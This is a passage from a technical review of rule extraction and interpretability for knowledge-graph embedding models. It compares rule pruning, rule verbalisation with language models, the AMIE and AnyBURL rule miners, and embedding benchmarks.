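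Removing rules may do little harm to accuracy but more to fidelity. Lumadjeng and colleagues reduced one of their models of loan defaults from 42 inputs to 7. The area under the precision-recall curve fell only from 0.886 to 0.885. Kendall's τ, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank cases, was 0.846 between the full and reduced models. Ignoring ties, this means that the two models ranked about 8% of pairs of cases in opposite orders.

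Ranking rules by confidence can put the wrong ones at the top. Sadeghian and colleagues asked two computer science students to read ranked lists from Neural-LP and DRUM and mark the first rule that seemed wrong. For "sister", Neural-LP's list had 3 correct rules before the first mistake, and DRUM's had 10. Under one of Neural-LP's top rules for "son", a person's brother is their son. This is another unwanted mixture, because the rule shares a condition with the correct rule that a son's brother is also a son. The students judged whether rules were true, not whether they described the model. Still, a reader who sees only the top few rules is unlikely to notice why a bad one is there.

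Merging similar rules preserves more of the information. A single rule for "married in either direction" could replace the two spouse rules for Francis II. With their combined weight of 3.859, it would give the same total if the knowledge base records every marriage in both directions. A marriage recorded in only one direction would count about twice as much as before. Hundreds of rules such as "born in Chicago implies US nationality" could similarly become one path rule about birthplaces, but that rule would also cover cities for which the embedding model has learned no such pattern.

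A program can also limit the number of rules while it learns them, by penalising each additional rule. In the example above, this penalty would favour the weights 0 and 2, which drop country of birth. The shorter explanation fits the training examples perfectly, but could lead a reader to think that birthplace doesn't matter. Lumadjeng and colleagues compared removing inputs after training with enforcing a limit during training. Both methods chose the same inputs on three of four datasets and nearly the same ones on the fourth, so the choice of method may matter little when a few inputs clearly dominate.

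It is hard to know in advance how far a program can reduce the number of rules. *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* (2025) found that predictions improved as the limit rose from 5 to 15 rules, then levelled off and were worse at 30. The model in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* has 120 patterns and inputs, far fewer than the 1,708 leaves (end points of decision trees) produced by the widely used program XGBoost, but reading them at ten seconds each would still take 20 minutes. Both results come from ordinary tables of data, and a knowledge base with hundreds of relations may well need more rules.

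Naming a repeated group of conditions shortens rules without changing what they derive. If 20 rules contain the chain "born in, then located in", defining it once as "birth country" replaces 40 conditions with 20, plus a definition of two conditions. Zhu, Huang and colleagues, in *Representation Learning Based Predicate Invention on Knowledge Graphs*, use relation embeddings to predict whether such a new relation is worth adding. However, readers have to learn each new term, and named concepts slowed people down in experiments by Lage and colleagues, where the names stood for arbitrary combinations. Lage and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Schmid and colleagues, in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes made simulation faster. Names would therefore probably help most readers only when they describe a recognisable concept, as "birth country" does and "concept 17"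 does not.

The last remedy is to show only the rules that apply to a given prediction, as XKE does. This loses nothing from the sum for that prediction, but it hides the rules that would apply if the facts were different and gives no overview of the model. A developer would find the strange rule about Hypatia's cause of death only by asking about Hypatia or someone similar. *Interactive Visual Exploration of Rule-Based Model Logic* combines filters with an overview, groups rules by topic and looks for contradictions between them. This helps an analyst decide what to read, but an important rule can stay hidden in a group that nobody opens.

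### Turning rules into sentences

A short rule can still be unreadable if its terms mean nothing to the reader. In Freebase, for example, one relation is named "/american_football/player_rushing_statistics/team", and some names join two such labels. Rule2Text uses large language models to put such rules into plain English, such as "Luxury resorts are in the high-end price range." AMIE mined these rules from recorded facts, not from an embedding model, but Horn rules extracted from an embedding model have the same form.

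Three annotators with experience of formal logic scored sentences for 100 rules from two large versions of Freebase. They rated each sentence from 1 to 5 for correctness (whether it included every part of the rule in the right logical order) and clarity (how easy and natural it was to read).

| Language model | Prompt | Correctness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | basic | 3.94 | 4.12 |
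| GPT-3.5 Turbo | with the types of the variables | 4.21 | 4.19 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | with types and reasoning steps | 4.28 | 4.26 |
| GPT-4o mini | with types and reasoning steps | 4.45 | 4.53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | with types and reasoning steps | 4.67 | 4.70 |

The types specify, for example, that x is a person and y is a city. A shorter paper, also called *Rule2Text* (Shirvani-Mahdavi, Wingfield and colleagues, 2025), sets out the reasoning steps. The language model identifies the parts of the rule, chooses a type for each variable, interprets each condition and combines them before it writes the sentence. Longer rules were harder, with Gemini's correctness at 4.80 for rules with one condition and 4.61 for rules with two. The language models tested are now well out of date, and current ones would probably do better.

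The scores do not measure simulatability, because the annotators could see the original rule and an example of it and did not have to predict anything from the sentences. Clearer sentences also don't reduce the number of rules. Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li mined 6,320 rules from FB15k-237 and 145,114 from a biomedical knowledge base. At ten seconds per sentence, reading them would take about 18 hours and 403 hours.

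Nobody can check that many sentences by hand either, so Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li also used Gemini to judge correctness. Gemini's scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the annotators' scores, where 1 would mean that both ranked the sentences in the same order. Gemini is therefore useful for finding weak sentences, but not reliable enough to replace human checks.

A clear sentence can also misstate the rule. When a knowledge base lacks types, the language model infers them from three random examples. For one rule about competitors at sports tournaments, all three examples involved tennis, so the model inferred the type "tennis player" for the variable, although the rule covers professional athletes in general. A reader who sees only the sentence could not tell that the rule is broader.

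## Learning rules from the data instead of from the network

Rule-mining programs learn readable rules directly from the recorded facts, without training an embedding model, and some predict missing facts about as well as many embedding models. This is a strong objection to rule distillation if the purpose is prediction, but a weaker one if an organisation already relies on an embedding model and wants to know how it behaves.

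### Rules about the world and rules about the model

A rule can hold in a model without holding in the facts. DistMult, for example, always satisfies "parent of(x, y) ⇒ parent of(y, x)" because its scores are symmetric. This rule has a confidence of 0 in the family knowledge base, so a rule miner would discard it. A sensible rule about people can also fail in a model, as the birthplace rule does for Dora in one TransE model.

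| Purpose | Where the rules should come from | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps in a knowledge base | the facts | only accuracy matters |
| Auditing a deployed model | the model | its verdicts have effects whether or not they are true |
| Finding the model's errors | both | a rule that holds in the model but not in the facts may be a mistake |

Mined rules can still suggest what a model has learned, since the model trained on the same facts. In the removal tests on DistMult and ConvE, for example, the AnyBURL explainer picked out facts that affected the models' predictions, although its rules came from the data. But a mined rule is only a guess about the model until someone tests it on the model.

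### How AMIE and AnyBURL find rules

AMIE starts with a general rule and makes it more specific by adding one condition at a time. For nationality, the first rule has no conditions and gives everyone every nationality. Adding "born in(x, y)" does not connect the country, z, to the conditions, so AMIE keeps this rule only as a step towards longer ones. Adding "located in(y, z)" makes that connection and completes the birthplace rule.

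*Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping* (Eiter, Soldà and Xia, 2026) describes two tests that AMIE applies. AMIE reports a longer rule only if the rule's confidence is higher than that of the shorter rule it came from. It also abandons any rule that accounts for less than a minimum share of the recorded conclusions, which was 1% in the original version. The birthplace rule accounts for two of the family's three recorded nationalities, or 67%.

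AnyBURL, which Meilicke, Chekol and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Anytime Bottom-Up Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion*, works in the opposite direction. It picks a recorded triple, such as (Ben, nationality, UK), and takes a random walk from one of its entities. A walk from Ben to Leeds and on to the UK joins the two ends of the triple, and replacing the names with variables gives the birthplace rule. A walk that stops at Leeds gives two rules with constants:

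- born in(x, Leeds) ⇒ nationality(x, UK), with a confidence of 1/3
- born in(x, y) ⇒ nationality(x, UK), with a confidence of 1/4

The rule about Leeds works even if the knowledge base doesn't record which country Leeds is in. To rank the possible answers to a question, AnyBURL gives each one the confidence of the best rule that derives it. A reader therefore needs only one rule to see where a score came from, whereas XKE adds up many weights.

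AnyBURL also requires different variables to stand for different entities. Without this requirement, the rule "parent of(x, a) ∧ parent of(b, a) ∧ married to(b, y) ⇒ married to(x, y)" can look reliable simply because x and b may be the same person, which would make the conclusion repeat one of the conditions. Meilicke, Chekol and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforced Anytime Bottom Up Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion*, tested the requirement on WN18 with rules of at least 50% confidence. The requirement cut the number of rules from 2,004 to 215 and raised Hits@1 from 73.9% to 93.8%.

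A user can stop AnyBURL at any time and use the rules it has found so far. It reached a Hits@10 of 68.6% on YAGO3-10 after 200 seconds, and another 800 seconds added only 0.4 percentage points.

### Test questions sorted by the rule that answers them

In *Fine-grained Evaluation of Rule- and Embedding-based Systems for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2018), Meilicke, Fink and colleagues used rules to find where embedding models fail. They wrote a simple rule learner, RuleN, and kept only the rules with one or two conditions and a confidence of at least 50%. They grouped the test questions by the most confident rule that gave the right answer. The table shows Hits@1 on FB15k. "Equivalence" covers pairs of relations that imply each other, including inverses, and "one-way" covers other rules with a single condition.

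| Rule that answers the question | Share of questions | AMIE | RuleN | HolE | RESCAL | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | 7.2% | 90.6% | 99.2% | 4.6% | 12.6% | 0.0% |
| Equivalence | 60% | 76.6% | 94.0% | 48.4% | 30.8% | 3.9% |
| One-way | 6.8% | 72.0% | 83.1% | 50.5% | 33.3% | 2.4% |
| Two conditions | 7.3% | 45.1% | 53.6% | 17.9% | 28.8% | 1.9% |
| None | 18.4% | 20.5% | 20.7% | 12.7% | 15.8% | 2.7% |
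| All questions | 100% | 64.7% | 77.2% | 36.6% | 26.7% | 3.1% |

RuleN leads in the first four rows partly because its own rules define the categories. The embedding models' low scores are more informative. These models often failed to rank the right answer first even when a short, reliable rule gave it.

The gap is much smaller for Hits@10, where TransE reached 79.6% overall and RuleN 87.0%. On symmetry questions, TransE had the right answer in its top ten 85.2% of the time but never in first place, because it always ranked the entity in the question first, the self-marriage flaw that follows from its formula. A mined symmetry rule would therefore describe part of what TransE learned but would mispredict TransE's top answer every time.

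FB15k-237 has few questions of the easy kinds. Rules with two conditions answer 14% of its questions, and no rule above 50% confidence answers the other 86%. On the 14%, RuleN had a Hits@10 of 69.1%, against 57.9% for TransE and 54.6% for RESCAL. On the other 86%, RuleN had 37.6%, behind TransE at 40.5% and RESCAL at 39.7%.

Meilicke and colleagues also consider FB15k-237 unrealistic. Its test set leaves out every pair of entities that the training data links directly. If a test question asked who murdered John, the answer could not be his wife, brother or boss, even if the training data contained many murders by relatives. A system that had learned this pattern would score lower because of it, and AMIE's Hits@10 rose by about 2% without its one-condition rules.

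### When imitation beats direct learning

XKE allows a more direct comparison because it can learn the same kind of path rules from either TransE's predictions or the true labels. Gusmão and colleagues tried both and got opposite results on their two datasets. TransE's own accuracy was 86.40% on NELL186 and 82.55% on FB13. The last column is calculated from the other two, using the share of examples with a path reported for XKE-TRUE.

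| Dataset | Rules trained on | Accuracy, all | With a path | No path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NELL186 | TransE's verdicts | 89.10% | 91.19% | 87% |
| NELL186 | true labels | 90.41% | 93.88% | 87% |
| FB13 | TransE's verdicts | 73.43% | 80.78% | 65% |
| FB13 | true labels | 56.62% | 71.88% | 38% |

On NELL186, rules learned directly from the data did better than rules trained on TransE's predictions, and the whole advantage came from examples with a path. Path rules suit this dataset better than TransE does, so rules trained on TransE's predictions reproduce some of its mistakes.

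On FB13, imitation was more accurate by almost 17 percentage points. Most of this gap need not mean that TransE had found patterns the rules could not learn from the labels, because about 70% of it comes from examples without a path, where no rule applies and only the bias decides. The two accuracies on those examples, 65% and 38%, add up to roughly 100%, as they would if one set of rules accepted nearly all such triples and the other rejected nearly all of them.

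The published F1 scores, which penalise both missed true triples and wrongly accepted false ones, point the same way. If half the test triples are true, the scores imply these acceptance rates on FB13:

| Rules trained on | True triples accepted | False triples accepted |
|---|---|---|
| TransE's verdicts | 91% | 44% |
| True labels | 46% | 32% |

The training data probably explain much of this. They contain two corrupted triples for every recorded one, so rules trained on the true labels reject by default. TransE accepts some corrupted triples too, so rules trained to imitate it have more examples of acceptance. TransE's thresholds also normally come from validation data with a mix of recorded and corrupted triples like that of the test set. Adjusting the direct rules' threshold on the same validation data might have closed much of the gap.

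Imitation can also help for a better reason, which is that a good embedding model corrects the label of a corrupted triple that is probably true, such as (Dora, nationality, UK). It can also label any number of new triples, which is useful when recorded facts are scarce. Corrected labels may account for some of the nine-point gap on FB13 examples with a path, although the bias affects those examples too. Imitation is therefore most promising when the embedding is clearly more accurate than rules learned directly from the data, but comparing the two fairly requires a properly chosen threshold for the direct rules.

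### Mining a knowledge base before and after completion

A rule miner can also describe a model if its input includes the model's predictions. In *On the Effectiveness of Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Jøsang, Guimarães and Ozaki ran AMIE on two knowledge bases before and after adding a model's predictions. One had six relations from WN18RR, and the other had six family relations from Wikidata, with about 250,000 triples.

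Each completion covered 1,000 chosen entities, which gave about six million candidate triples. The researchers added the candidates that the model ranked first, in the top four, or in the top seven. These three cutoffs, combined with four ways of choosing the entities, gave 12 completions per model. The original facts yielded 10 rules for WN18RR and 94 for the family data. The table shows how many new rules appeared across the completions.

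| Source of the added triples | New rules, WN18RR | New rules, family |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0 | 0 |
| ComplEx | 7 | 43 |
| DistMult | 5 | 90 |
| TransE | 659 | 986 |

Many of the TransE rules are absurd. One says that a person's spouse is also their father, and another that people are married to their grandmothers:

child(z, x) ∧ mother(z, y) ⇒ spouse(x, y).

Here x is z's child and y is z's mother. Jøsang and colleagues attribute such rules to TransE's formula. "Sibling", "spouse" and "relative" are symmetric, so their vectors shrink to almost zero. Nothing in the data distinguishes "mother" from "father", so these two get nearly the same vector, and "child" gets the opposite vector.

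The procedure itself can create false facts. A person has one father, so adding the top seven candidates adds at least six wrong ones, however good the model is. But DistMult and ComplEx produced far fewer new rules under the same procedure, so TransE is probably responsible for most of the difference. This problem was not visible in TransE's link prediction scores, which were high on the family data, with a Hits@10 of 99% and an MRR of 0.93.

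Comparing the two lists of rules is a practical way to look for errors. A rule that appears only after completion describes the model's predictions, and a developer can check whether it makes sense. For instance, DistMult's completions produced "mother(x, y) ⇒ child(x, y)", which implies that every person's mother is also their child.

### Combining rules and embeddings

Boschin, Jain and colleagues (2022) point out in *Combining Embeddings and Rules for Fact Prediction* that a rule uses only the relations it mentions, while an embedding can draw on everything recorded about an entity. But rules can be explained, and they can handle numbers and dates, which embedding models usually discard.

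Some hybrid systems use rules to shape the embedding. One method that Boschin and colleagues describe starts from a ComplEx model with non-negative entity vectors. To make "capital of" imply "located in", it keeps each real coordinate of the "capital of" vector no larger than the matching coordinate for "located in", and makes the imaginary coordinates equal. A pair of entities then never scores lower for "located in" than for "capital of". If both relations use the same threshold for accepting a fact, the developer knows that the rule holds and doesn't need to extract it.

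Other systems rely more on training. KALE mines rules from TransE embeddings and then retrains the embeddings on the facts and rules together, while IterE alternates between updating the rules and the embeddings. ReasonKGE uses a logical reasoner to find predictions that break known constraints, such as (Elvis, has nationality, Priscilla), and trains the model to reject them. This could prevent errors like the one behind Hypatia's explanation. None of these methods guarantees that the finished model's predictions will follow every rule.

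A simpler approach combines only the predictions of rule-based and embedding systems. In the 2018 experiments, Meilicke and colleagues fitted a weight for each system and relation. The combination reached an MRR of 0.326 on FB15k-237, compared with 0.260 for RuleN, the best single system. On WN18, where rules already did very well, it was slightly worse than RuleN. In *Why a Naive Way to Combine Symbolic and Latent Knowledge Base Completion...* (2021), Meilicke, Betz and Stuckenschmidt present a later method that combines rules and embeddings after training. It improved the results for every model and dataset tested.

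Better predictions may come with poorer explanations. *Ontology-Enhanced Knowledge Graph Completion using Large Language Models* (2025) argues that neuro-symbolic methods such as KALE and IterE sacrifice some of the precision and interpretability of symbolic reasoning. A mixed score has the same problem, since the rules account for only part of it. Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt instead learn vectors for mined rules and use those vectors to decide how several rules combine into one score, so every prediction still comes from rules that a person can look up.

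### Rule miners and embeddings on current benchmarks

In *Oracle, will I ever learn?* (2026), Méroué, Gandon and Monnin ran 12 models 20 times each on three datasets. The table gives average MRR for seven of the models. NBFNet is a graph neural network that searches for paths between entities. The row for a one-hour run comes from Eiter and colleagues.

| Model | WN18RR | FB15k-237 | CoDEx-S |
|---|---|---|---|
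| AMIE, default settings | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| AnyBURL, default settings | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| AnyBURL, one hour | 0.50 | 0.33 | – |
| TransE | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| DistMult | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| RESCAL | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| ComplEx | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| NBFNet | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

AnyBURL performs about as well as the embedding models on WN18RR. On FB15k-237 it does much worse with default settings, but only slightly worse after running for an hour. Some of the improvement may come from the treatment of ties, which are common because one rule can give many candidates the same score. Méroué and colleagues put the correct answer last among tied candidates, while the formula that Eiter and colleagues give puts it first.

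Embedding models have also improved since 2018, mainly through better training. RESCAL's MRR on FB15k-237 was 0.25 in the experiments with RuleN and is now 0.36, so the earlier finding that rule learners match or beat most embeddings no longer holds on that dataset.

Rule miners are more consistent from run to run than embedding models, though. AMIE gave the same answers in every run. On CoDEx-S, taking the best of 20 runs for each question raised AnyBURL's MRR only from 0.30 to 0.31, but raised RESCAL's from 0.40 to 0.54. On FB15k-237, the two rule miners also tended to get different questions right than the embedding models did, which is another reason not to treat mined rules as a description of an embedding.

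Mined rule sets are not always readable either. AnyBURL learned about 6.2 million rules for FB15k-237 in an hour, judging by the counts that Eiter and colleagues publish. Keeping only the 1% with the highest support left about 62,000 rules, which would take 172 hours to read at ten seconds each. It also lowered MRR from 0.332 to 0.295, slightly below TransE. Choosing rules by AMIE's variant of confidence gave an MRR of only 0.092, because many very reliable rules rarely apply.

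WN18RR, with only 11 relations, is far easier to summarise. A set of 64 rules reached an MRR of 0.42 on it, compared with 0.24 for TransE, and a person could read the rules in 11 minutes.
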